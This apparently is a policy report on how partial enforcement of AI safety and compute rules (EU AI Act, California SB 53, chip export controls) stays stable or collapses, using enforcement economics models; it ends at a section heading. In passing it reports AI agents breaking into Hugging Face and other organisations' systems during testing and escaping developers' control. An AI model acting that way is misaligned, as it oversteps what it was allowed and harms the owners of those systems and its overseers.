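# Partial enforcement of AI safety and compute rules: when it is stable and when it fails

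## What partial enforcement is and which AI rules have it

A rule is partially enforced when the enforcer fails to detect some violations, or detects them and does not punish them. Almost every rule is partially enforced. Drivers speed and taxpayers hide income, often without consequence, yet speed limits and tax codes have worked tolerably for decades. Other partially enforced rules have failed because people saw violations go unpunished and began to commit them too, and some treaties have ended in open breach or in retaliation between their members. Governments now have rules on advanced AI and the computing power behind it, and they enforce these only partially as well. How closely an enforcer has to watch and how hard it has to punish depends partly on whether partial enforcement will last, gradually weaken the rules, or end in open breach.

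One duty in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, illustrates the problem well because anyone can check it online. Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The AI Office, the branch of the European Commission that enforces the duty, has few people to build a case for such a fine. It had 145 staff in July 2026. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according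 to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Meanwhile, apparent violations are publicly documented. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by a research group in Dublin, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models for which the group found no summary but thinks the law requires one. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. The group calls its count preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist, because developers publish them in no consistent place or format. The count could also be too low, because some published summaries may not be detailed enough to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) provides the method behind a grading scale from A+ to F, on which every summary graded so far from OpenAI,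 Anthropic and Meta gets a D+ for usefulness. The AI Office must decide whether a D+ summary is "sufficiently detailed", and AIAL says the office is looking into it.

### The terms

The violation rate is the share of those bound by a rule who break it in a given period. Even in this simple case, the rate depends on whether one counts models or companies. Of the 126 models, 46 (37%) lack a summary. But the duty falls on companies, and 13 of the 32 developers on AIAL's lists (41%) are missing at least one summary.

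Detection probability is the chance that a given violation is found and proved. It is close to one for a missing web page but far lower for most other AI duties, because they concern a company's internal conduct, which outsiders learn about only if the company or an employee tells them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, and had disclosed 27. The AI Office has opened one channel for complaints and another for whistleblowers, which can raise the detection probability without more inspectors.

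The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the loss a violator then suffers. The maximum fine is a poor guide to it, because the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement under the AI Act, and the EU's Court of Justice may reduce or cancel the fine afterwards. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If the usual fine were a tenth of that and the AI Office proved one violation in five, the expected penalty would be €6 million.

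Whether €6 million deters anyone depends on the gain from violation, meaning what a violator saves or earns by breaking the rule. Skipping a training summary saves mostly some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment. Skipping safeguards during training and testing may save much more. OpenAI tightened its own safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was not a neutral source, since it was asking for a law that would put similar burdens on its rivals. But in a race between laboratories, avoiding a delay of some weeks could easily be worth more than €6 million.

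Enforcement capacity is the number of cases an enforcer can investigate and punish in a given period. Outsiders mostly have to guess at it from staff numbers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) puts the combined staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The policy group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. No one knows yet how many cases 71 people can handle against companies with large legal departments, since the office has had its powers only since August 2026.

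Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a rule binds 100 developers. The enforcer can handle five cases a year, chosen at random from the violators, and the fine is €30 million. Ten developers have unusually high compliance costs and would each save €40 million by breaking the rule, so they violate it every year, as they would even if they were certain to be fined. With ten violators and five cases, each violator has a 50% chance of being fined and an expected penalty of €15 million. The other ninety developers would each save only €10 million by violating the rule, so they comply. The violation rate therefore stays at 10% from year to year, and half of the violations go unpunished.

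Now suppose two of the ninety that comply start violating. With five cases among twelve violators, the expected penalty is €12.5 million, still more than the €10 million each of the two saves. They lose money on average, so they stop. The 10% violation rate is therefore a stable equilibrium, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

If six start violating together, the expected penalty drops to €9.4 million and violating pays for everyone. Others join, each lowering the risk for the rest, and once all 100 violate, the expected penalty is €1.5 million. The tipping point, the violation rate above which violations keep rising instead of falling back, is 15% here. The fine and the staff stay the same throughout. Someone who saw only the quiet years at 10% could not have told how close the tipping point was.

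### The stability test

Whether partial enforcement of a rule is stable depends on whether something pushes violations back down when they rise a little. A low violation rate or a high maximum fine isn't enough to show that this will happen. The push can come from an enforcer with spare capacity, rivals who complain, employees who report violations, or customers who take their business elsewhere.

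The training summaries would probably have failed this test in 2025. The duty applied to new models from August of that year, but the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and found only a short paragraph on training data for each, with far less detail than the official template requires. All three companies had acknowledged the duty by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Open Future suspected a "game of chicken" in which each company waited for another to publish the first complete summary. If that is right, each omission made the next one more comfortable, and there was no opposing pressure to publish.

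Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, from two of the model families that Open Future had criticised, now appear on AIAL's list with published summaries and middling grades. The list does not show when each summary was published, so we cannot tell from it whether the threat of fines prompted them. Without a count of violations from before August 2026, we can only infer whether the violation rate has risen or fallen.

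Regulators may not need fines to push companies to comply, either. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, and its early cases brought no fines in the first year. Christoph says platforms still took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. This is an informed impression, since Christoph gives no compliance figures.

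### Three outcomes

Where something pushes violations back down when they rise, the violation rate stays steady. Some developers break the rule and the enforcer catches some of them, but the rule still influences what most developers do.

Where nothing does, companies gradually stop following the rule. This can happen simply because an overloaded enforcer has too many cases to handle, as in the invented case above. Norm erosion, a fall in willingness to comply or to report others caused by seeing violations go unanswered, makes the decline harder to reverse. A company that broke a rule because it was likely to get away with it will stop when that becomes less likely. But new inspectors may achieve much less at a company whose lawyers and engineers no longer take the rule seriously, and where an employee who would once have reported a breach no longer sees the point. Christoph urged the AI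 Office to find gaps early for this reason, before they "harden into accepted practice". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the new powers, similarly told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Both were making predictions before enforcement began.

Escalation is a move from hidden or minor breaches to open or larger ones, or from a breach to retaliation. Leniency can encourage it when a violator who got away with a small breach openly tries a bigger one. Punishment can also provoke it, especially when a powerful state backs the violator. When the EU announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and, as Soares recounts, threatened "a very big price". An enforcer who takes such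 a threat seriously may leave the next violation unpunished, which avoids escalation but erodes the norm.

A steady violation rate is the best of these outcomes, but for some AI rules it would still be a bad one, because a single violation can do severe or permanent harm. A training summary that appears a year late harms copyright holders and researchers, but most of the harm can be repaired. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot be recovered once copies are in circulation. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most capable models, is aimed at harm this serious. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An enforcer could tolerate 10% of summaries being late, but not 10% of developers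 skipping the containment of a dangerous model, even if that rate held steady.

This problem is worse because only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a group of six, the smallest possible change is one company starting or ceasing to violate the rules, which moves the violation rate by 17 percentage points.

### The AI rules in question

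Besides the training summary, the EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, and it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model itself and, in the extreme case, have it taken off the market. What counts as a violation is partly unsettled. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests, lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers testing before release (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

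SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and describe their risk assessments with each new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, with a penalty of at most $1 million each (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

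Companies began publishing their own safety commitments before either law existed. A developer typically states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will put in place if it finds them. For years, only the company itself and its critics enforced these commitments. SB 53 changed this for large developers in California by making it a violation of state law for a developer not to follow its own framework. But the law also lets a developer rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company under pressure can therefore lower its standard without adding to the count of violations.

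US export controls on AI chips require a licence to ship the most powerful chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, enforces them. Their purpose is more national security than safety. They are meant to keep a rival state from gaining military and technological strength, and they do not regulate how carefully the buyer trains a model. This report includes them because they have the longest enforcement record of any rule on computing power, dating back to October 2022, and because smuggling a chip poses the same problems of detection and punishment as hiding one from a safety inspector would.

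International limits on AI development exist only as proposals. Most would cap the computing power that a company or state may use to train a model, and would leave enforcement to member states or a new agency. The closest effort with government backing is a more modest initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway lead, 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports, while the US government opposes international regulation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such a body could raise the probability of detection, but governments would still have to impose the penalties, and some would be judging their own companies.

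## Models in which partial enforcement holds

Economists have modelled partial enforcement since the 1960s. In several of their models, the violation rate stabilizes even though most violations go unpunished. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the enforcer, which determine whether a heavier fine reduces violations a lot, a little or not at all.

### Becker's condition and the cheapest policy

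Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treated breaking the law as an economic choice in which people offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A company that cares only about its average profit would therefore comply if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from violation, which is the rule the hypothetical developers in the previous section followed.

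Compliance costs some firms more than others, so a given expected penalty will deter only some of them. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of enforcement models, therefore expresses the compliance rate as the share of firms whose compliance cost is no greater than the expected penalty. This rate is steady because the probability of detection is fixed, which means one firm's violation doesn't make it safer for the next to violate.

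Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" Stigler (1974) answered in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that enforcement costs money, so a society aims for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. Enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but at some point the money would do more good elsewhere.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) proved in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that the best policy sets the expected fine below the harm that a violation does. Suppose each violation does €10 million of harm and the largest possible fine is €30 million. If the enforcer catches one violator in three, the expected fine is €10 million, and only companies that gain more than that will violate. If the enforcer then cuts inspections by a tenth, the chance of detection falls to 30% and the expected fine to €9 million. Companies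 that gain between €9 million and €10 million will now violate too. Each does €10 million of harm, so society's net loss from each is at most €1 million, while it saves a tenth of the inspection budget. The first small cut in inspections therefore does society almost no net harm, and the enforcer should keep cutting until the extra loss from a further cut matches the saving.

This argument counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society, which Stigler doubted was right for many crimes. It also assumes that some companies gain nearly as much from a violation as it harms others. That is plausible for a rule requiring a training summary. But if skipping containment saves a developer €50 million and causes €1 billion in expected harm, society loses €950 million, and the same calculation would justify spending almost that much to prevent the violation. The cheapest policy may therefore deter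 almost all of the most dangerous violations.

### Why very high fines fail

Becker's condition seems to make enforcement almost free. A 30% chance of a €30 million fine and a 3% chance of a €300 million fine both give an expected fine of €9 million, but the larger fine needs only a tenth of the inspections. Polinsky and Shavell showed that if violators care only about the average fine, the cheapest policy is to fine them everything they own and inspect as rarely as a fine that large allows.

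Many violators cannot pay large fines. If a start-up has €20 million in assets, a €300 million fine deters it no more than a €20 million one, and at a 3% chance of detection its expected penalty is only €600,000. Large companies can deliberately put themselves in the same position. Heyes cites American evidence that corporations moved their environmentally riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, which shielded the parent company from liability. The biggest AI developers could pay very large fines, but the law may not allow fines that large. Under SB 53, a company that saves more than $1 million from a violation could profit even if California were certain to catch it, unless the publicity cost it more than the fine.

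Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, as Becker noted. He pointed out that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England many lesser crimes were punishable by death, but the courts seldom carried out the penalty. If doubling a fine halves the chance that a court will impose it, the expected penalty does not change.

Even when courts do impose the maximum, it can encourage violators to commit more serious violations or hide what they have done. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that faces the same ruinous fine for a late report as for a missing safeguard has no reason to stop at the late report. High fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own accidents. Heyes gives the example of oil tanker captains, who may keep quiet about a spill if the penalty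 is too heavy, which delays the clean-up. High fines could likewise discourage developers from filing the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

High fines also give firms more reason to contest enforcement or make inspection harder. In a model by Nowell and Shogren that Heyes describes, a higher fine can increase illegal dumping because it leads firms to spend more on contesting enforcement. In another model in the survey, firms can make their operations harder to inspect. Heavier penalties and more frequent inspections encourage them to do so, while more thorough inspections discourage it.

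Finally, violators may respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which Becker reported as a common view among people with judicial experience. In the model, this means that offenders like taking risks. If they do, replacing inspections with larger fines will increase offences even though the expected penalty stays the same.

### The inspection game

In Becker's model, the enforcer chooses a probability of detection and keeps to it. Real inspectors respond to what they find. For example, a police officer who never catches anyone speeding on a road will probably stop going there. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a responsive opponent's behavior as if it had a fixed probability, like the weather. The alternative is to model enforcement as a game in which each side anticipates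 the other.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard inspection game. A company gains g by violating the rules and pays a penalty p if an inspector comes. The inspector pays k for each inspection and earns a reward r for each violation found. Inspections always find violations, and the model assumes that p > g and r > k.

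No fixed pair of choices can last in this game. If every company complies, inspections are a waste of money and the inspectors stop. Companies can then violate the rules without penalty and start to do so, which makes inspections worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides mix their choices, so some companies violate the rules and inspectors carry out some inspections.

To find the equilibrium, let x be the violation rate and y the share of companies inspected. An inspection earns xr − k on average. Inspectors will inspect more if this is positive and less if it is negative, so in equilibrium it must be zero, which gives x = k/r. A company that violates earns g − yp on average. This must also be zero, which gives y = g/p.

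If k = 1, r = 10, g = 20 and p = 100, then 10% of companies violate the rules and inspectors visit 20% of all companies. Doubling the penalty to 200 lowers the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the violation rate at 10%, because p does not appear in the formula for x. The heavier penalty deters companies at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and cut back, and companies return to violating until the expected penalty is again 20, the same as their gain. The heavier penalty therefore saves the public money on enforcement but does not increase compliance.

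This is the paradox of penalties, which Tsebelis stated in the title of a second article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990). Tsebelis reported in a third, *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), that two more complicated models gave the same result. In their commentary *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) judged that the underlying criticism of policy analysis had "weathered the storm of commentaries".

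In this game, the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's incentives. If the reward for catching a violator doubles to 20, the violation rate halves to 5%. Whistleblowers can also reduce the rate, because a good tip lowers the cost of finding a violation. Political pressure raises the rate. If threats from a foreign government triple an agency's cost of opening an investigation, the violation rate triples to 30%.

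The paradox depends on several assumptions about the inspector, and it disappears if they change:

- **The inspector cannot commit to a policy.** Suppose the law required the agency to inspect 21% of companies every year, chosen at random, whatever it found. The expected penalty would be 21, more than the gain of 20, and nobody would violate. With the doubled penalty, 11% would be enough. Becker's result returns, but the agency has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing.
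- **The inspector's reward comes from catching violators, and prevention earns nothing.** This is often realistic. Stigler complained that the US Federal Trade Commission justified its budget with the number of plants it had inspected and cases it had settled.
- **The reward does not depend on the penalty.** An agency may get more credit for a €200 million fine than for a €100 million one. If its reward doubles along with the penalty, the violation rate falls to 5%.
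- **The inspector always has enough capacity.** Suppose an agency can inspect only 15% of companies. At a penalty of 100 the expected penalty is 15, and every company violates. Doubling the penalty brings the required inspection rate down to 10%, which the agency can manage, and violations fall from 100% to 10%.

The capacity assumption matters most for AI rules. The paradox applies to an agency that could inspect more but chooses not to. An agency with a few dozen staff supervising very large companies may already be inspecting as much as it can, in which case heavier penalties would help.

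Nothing pulls the system back to the equilibrium, which is another weakness. Ishikawa and Fontanari let companies and inspectors copy others who are doing better, and found that the two rates then circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Violations rise, then inspections rise, then violations fall, then inspections fall, and the cycle repeats. Over a whole cycle, violations still average k/r and inspections g/p, so the paradox still holds on average. But 10% is not a stable equilibrium, because after a disturbance the system settles into a wider or narrower circle instead of returning.

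These circles last forever only if the numbers of companies and inspectors are infinite. With finite numbers, chance eventually leads all the companies or all the inspectors to do the same thing. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime almost always died out when the penalty was very large, which is the effect penalties are usually expected to have. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain, because nearly all the inspectors ended up inspecting. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty no longer mattered, and the outcome depended on where the system started. If crime began below k/r, inspectors found too little of it to make inspecting worthwhile, so they stopped, and everyone then turned to crime.

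I would not set a fine on the basis of these simulations.

The players only copy each other, so a behaviour that dies out never returns, whereas a real company can think of breaking a rule by itself. The result for large penalties also depends on how the model scales the speed of copying, since a large penalty slows the inspectors down while offenders who get caught still reform at once. The model's more useful lesson is that inspectors can give up when violations are rare. With only a handful of frontier developers, a few quiet years could easily persuade a government that it no longer needs its inspectors.

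*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same instability when applying the game to AI training. One model writes code and another decides whether to flag it as wrong. Heavier penalties for bad code make the auditing model check less, and in general training does not settle at the mixed equilibrium. The paper's solution is a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both models, which cut false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. It also penalizes the auditor for false alarms, which matter for human regulators too. If investigating an innocent company lowers the payoff of the inspector in the earlier example by an extra 2, through complaints and embarrassment, inspections break even only when 25% of companies violate, up from 10%.

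### Targeting companies by their record

In the models so far, the enforcer ignores past violations. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) showed how much an agency can gain by taking them into account. The model was meant to explain why American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time although regulators rarely fined them. Whether they did is an empirical question, but the mechanism is interesting either way. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives the formulas behind the following example.

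Suppose compliance costs each firm 10 per period, and firms value a cost in the next period at 95% of the same cost today. The agency divides the firms into two groups. In the lightly watched group, it inspects each firm with 10% probability and fines nobody, but it moves any violator it finds into the closely watched group. There it inspects each firm with 50% probability and fines violators 12. A firm that passes an inspection there has a 50% chance of returning to the lightly watched group, so a firm that complies has a 25% chance of leaving each period.

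Looking at one period alone, a firm should violate even in the watched group, because complying costs 10 and the expected fine is only 6. But complying also buys a chance of getting out. To see what that is worth, take a firm that complies when watched and violates otherwise. Let L be the total of its present and future costs, discounted to today, if it starts in the lightly watched group, and W the same total if it starts in the watched group:

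L = 0.95 × (0.1 × W + 0.9 × L)

W = 10 + 0.95 × (0.25 × L + 0.75 × W)

The solution is L = 49.7 and W = 75.8, so getting out is worth 26.1. A 25% chance of this in the next period is worth 0.95 × 0.25 × 26.1 = 6.2 today. Subtracting this from the compliance cost of 10 leaves 3.8, which is less than the expected fine of 6, so the firm complies. In the lightly watched group it still pays to violate, because the risk of being moved costs only 0.95 × 0.1 × 26.1 = 2.5. Comparing the total costs of the possible strategies gives the same answer:

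| Strategy | Total cost, starting lightly watched | Total cost, starting watched |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |
| Comply only when watched | 49.7 | 75.8 |
| Never comply | 78.6 | 120 |

Each period, 10% of the lightly watched firms move into the watched group and 25% of the watched firms move out. With 100 firms, these flows balance when about 71 are lightly watched and 29 are watched, with seven moving each way. About 29% of firms therefore comply at any time. The agency carries out about 21 inspections per period and never collects a fine. It finds a violation in all seven inspections of lightly watched firms and in none of the 14 inspections of watched firms.

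If the agency spread the same 21 inspections evenly over all 100 firms and fined every violator 12, the expected fine would be about 2.6 and no firm would comply. Evenly spread inspections would deter violations only if the agency inspected at least 83% of firms each period. Economists use the term "enforcement leverage" for the extra deterrence that comes from targeting.

Unlike the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game, this one is stable. If the watched group somehow grew to 50 firms, 12 or 13 would leave in the next period and five would enter, and the number would keep falling towards 29. But the equilibrium requires an agency that can commit to its policy. Its inspectors must spend two-thirds of their time on firms that are complying, and must let off every violator they find elsewhere. An agency that judged its inspectors by the violations they found would send them all to the lightly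 watched group, which would remove the threat that makes the watched firms comply.

Firms must also care about the future. In this example, they stop complying if they value next period's costs at less than about 78% of today's. An AI developer that expects the next year to decide who wins the race may well be that impatient. In the evolutionary model in Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation between firms and regulators also lasted only if firms cared enough about future encounters, and if the regulator was both "vengeful and forgiving". Harrington's agency is both when it moves firms into and out of the watched group.

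Harrington also assumed that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in a paper also called *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the results may not hold without these assumptions. In the example above, the lightly watched group faces no fine, so even a firm that could comply at a cost of 1 will violate there. Fining violators 12 in both groups would make that firm comply, because its expected fine would be 1.2. But it would also make the lightly watched group less attractive, so firms with higher costs would have less incentive to comply in order to return to it.

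Other economists have changed how firms move between groups. Coria and Zhang (2015), in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, found that an agency can deter more violations if it also considers whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology. Cason and Gangadharan describe a harsher variant by Greenberg, which adds a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave. This greatly reduces violations if inspectors never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the agency has to inspect all of them every period. That would be a serious risk for AI rules, where lawyers still disagree about what counts as a violation. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory test, people responded in the direction Harrington's model predicts, though less sharply.

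### Tolerating one breach to prevent another

An agency can also overlook violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another. In a 1999 model by Heyes and Rickman, summarised in Heyes's survey, the agency enforces two rules against the same firm. Complying with each costs 15, and the maximum penalty for each is 10. Even if the agency detects and punishes every violation, the firm will break both rules, since paying 20 in penalties is cheaper than paying 30 to comply. If the agency offers to ignore violations of one rule when the firm complies with the other, the firm accepts, because it then pays 15 instead of 20. Its compliance rises from zero to 50%.

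But the agency doesn't know which firms need such an offer. A firm that could comply with each rule for 8 would have obeyed both to avoid the penalties, so the deal reduces its compliance from 100% to 50%. Suppose compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, independently for each rule. With a penalty of 10, the agency gets 25% compliance if it punishes everyone and 37.5% if it offers everyone the deal. With a penalty of 30, it gets 75% by punishing everyone and only 50% with the deal. The deal therefore makes sense when penalties are low compared with the cost of complying.

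The EU's AI Office could try something similar by overlooking a thin training summary from a developer that gave the office full access to its safety tests. The office would have to choose which rule to relax, though, because a developer given the choice would comply with whichever rule was cheaper, and would probably offer a better training summary in return for leniency on safeguards.

Private lawsuits usually add to deterrence by raising the chance that a violator has to pay. But Heyes concludes from this model and Harrington's that a lawsuit may reduce overall compliance if it targets a violation the agency is deliberately tolerating in return for compliance elsewhere, because it takes away the firm's reward for cooperating. Outside complaints are therefore most useful where the agency has missed a violation or lacks the staff to pursue it.

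### What the models hold fixed

All of these models take the gain from violation as given. In the inspection game, a rise in the gain from 20 to 40 leaves the violation rate at 10%, but only because inspectors visit 40% of companies instead of 20%. In the Harrington example, firms in the watched group comply as long as compliance costs less than about 15.8. If competition pushed the cost from 10 to 16, compliance would drop from 29% to zero, with no change in the agency's inspections or fines. The gain from skipping AI safeguards may rise in this way when a rival is about to release a stronger model.

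The models also leave out norms. Their firms comply only when it pays, so they have no sense of obligation to lose. In Harrington's model, 71 of 100 firms violate in every period and the agency does not penalize the seven it catches, but this never leads the other 29 to take the rule less seriously. The model also leaves out the possibility that employees stop reporting violations after seeing their reports ignored, which would lower the chance of detection.

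Enforcement capacity is the other fixed quantity. The inspection game has no upper limit on inspections, and Harrington's agency always inspects half of the watched firms, however many there are. Suppose instead that the agency can carry out at most 21 inspections per period, and that a scandal puts 50 of the 100 firms in the watched group. After five inspections in the lightly watched group, it has 16 left for the 50 watched firms, so their chance of inspection falls from 50% to 32%. Watched firms are better off complying only if that chance is at least 37%. If they expect the lower rate to last, they begin to violate the rule, so none can pass an inspection and leave the group. More firms join them each period until all 100 are in the watched group, violating the rule and facing an expected fine of about 2.5.

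## Models in which partial enforcement breaks down

The agency in the Harrington example lost control when a scandal left it with more firms to watch than it could inspect. Limited enforcement capacity can cause the same problem in much simpler settings, as in the hypothetical case of the hundred developers. Violations can also lead to more violations when the enforcer has plenty of staff, if people stop reporting what they see or firms stop believing that an inspector will come.

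### Too many violations to punish

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, the policy scholar Mark Kleiman summarises a 2009 paper he wrote with Beau Kilmer and explains the problem using two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and being punished for breaking it costs $15. The enforcer can punish only one person per round. A lone violator is certain to pay $15, so he would rather comply. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $7.50, so both would rather violate. Al moves first and knows that Bob will copy him, so he violates. Bob follows, and the enforcer punishes one of them every round without ever stopping them.

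If the enforcer could punish two people per round, both would comply and it would punish nobody. More enforcement capacity can therefore lead to less punishment.

Suppose there are ten firms with the same costs, an enforcer can punish three of them per round, and each firm judges the risk by the number of violations in the previous round. After four violations, firms expect a violator to face a 75% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $11.25, so all ten comply. After five, the chance is 60% and the expected penalty is $9, so all ten violate. They then keep violating every round, because with ten violations and only three punishments the expected penalty is $4.50.

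If the enforcer can punish M firms and v firms violate, the expected penalty is the penalty F multiplied by M/v. Violating pays once this is less than the compliance cost C, which happens when more than MF/C firms violate. This tipping point is 4.5 firms here, and the same formula gives the 15% tipping point for the hundred developers in the first section. *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) gives the condition for removing the tipping point. With N firms, the penalty has to be at least CN/M, which is $33.33 in the example. At a penalty of $34, violating would not pay even if all ten firms did it.

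The example is more abrupt than real life because all ten firms have the same costs and change their minds together. If costs differ, a few firms may violate permanently while the rest comply, as the ten high-cost developers did in the first section. The important assumption is that enforcement capacity stays fixed while violations rise. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) found that several equilibria arise naturally when enforcers choose their resources in advance and cannot expand them quickly. Most regulators are in that position. The AI Office, for example, could not hire fast enough to meet a sudden wave of violations.

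### Getting back to compliance

Suppose all ten firms are violating and the enforcer doubles its capacity from three punishments per round to six. The expected penalty rises to $9, which is still less than the cost of complying, so the enforcer punishes twice as many firms but all ten still violate. With seven punishments, the expected penalty is $10.50 and everyone complies. In the next round, the firms see that there were no violations in the previous one, so the enforcer can return to three punishments per round and the firms will keep complying.

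Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, describes a larger case. A thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 fine, and one warden can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3. Four wardens would raise it to $12, more than the price of parking legally, but commuters might take weeks or months to notice. Kleiman thought that using ten wardens for a week could cost less overall, because people notice certain punishment faster than a moderate change in the odds. At the old rate, an illegal parker had a one in a thousand chance of getting tickets three days in a row, so anyone who got them would suspect that something had changed.

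More surprisingly, Kleiman claims that an enforcer can restore compliance without extra capacity by announcing whom it will punish first. If Al knows he will be punished whenever he and Bob both violate the rules, he complies. Bob then complies too, because he would be the only violator and so would be punished.

The enforcer can number the ten firms and announce that it will always punish the violators with the lowest numbers. Firms 1 to 3 are then certain to pay $15 if they violate, so they comply. The other seven go on violating, and the enforcer punishes firms 4 to 6. Those three see that no firm ahead of them is using up the enforcer's capacity, so they comply in the next round, and the enforcer punishes firms 7 to 9. Violations fall from ten to seven, then four, then one, then zero, and the enforcer punishes seven times in total. If it had picked violators at random, it would have punished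 three firms in every round indefinitely. Firms that could think several steps ahead would all comply immediately, and the enforcer would never have to punish anyone.

An announced order works only if the enforcer can catch whoever is first in the order and carry out the threat. Kleiman warned that bluffing makes later threats less credible, including those of other agencies. Erev and colleagues simulated people who learn from experience and compared random punishment with a policy of punishing the earliest violations. When the enforcer detected only 10% of violations, the violation rate was 54% under the early-punishment policy and 60% under random punishment, although the simulation raised the fine to keep the expected penalty the same. At 30% detection, the rates were 29% and 62%. An announced order would therefore suit missing training summaries, which anyone can look up, much better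 than safety incidents that a developer does not disclose.

Erev and colleagues also tried the policy on 80 students in groups of four, who chose between two buttons 200 times. One button always gave one point. The other gave three points, or nothing if the experimenters punished the choice. When the experimenters punished one randomly chosen violator per round, students chose the second button 67% of the time. When they punished the first 200 violations, students chose it 8% of the time, and the experimenters needed only 56 punishments on average instead of more than 190. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of early punishment. Both policies allowed 200 punishments in total, but early punishment let the experimenters punish all four students in the same round, while an agency with a fixed staff cannot use capacity from later rounds in this way.

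Compliance in these models is also vulnerable to coordination among the firms. If all ten violate, each pays an average of $4.50 per round instead of $10. Kleiman doubted that a thousand commuters would ever organise a mass violation, but half a dozen frontier developers could do it in one meeting or by watching each other. An announced order makes such a pact harder to keep, because the first firms in line are certain to pay the full penalty while the others benefit.

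### When partners stop reporting each other

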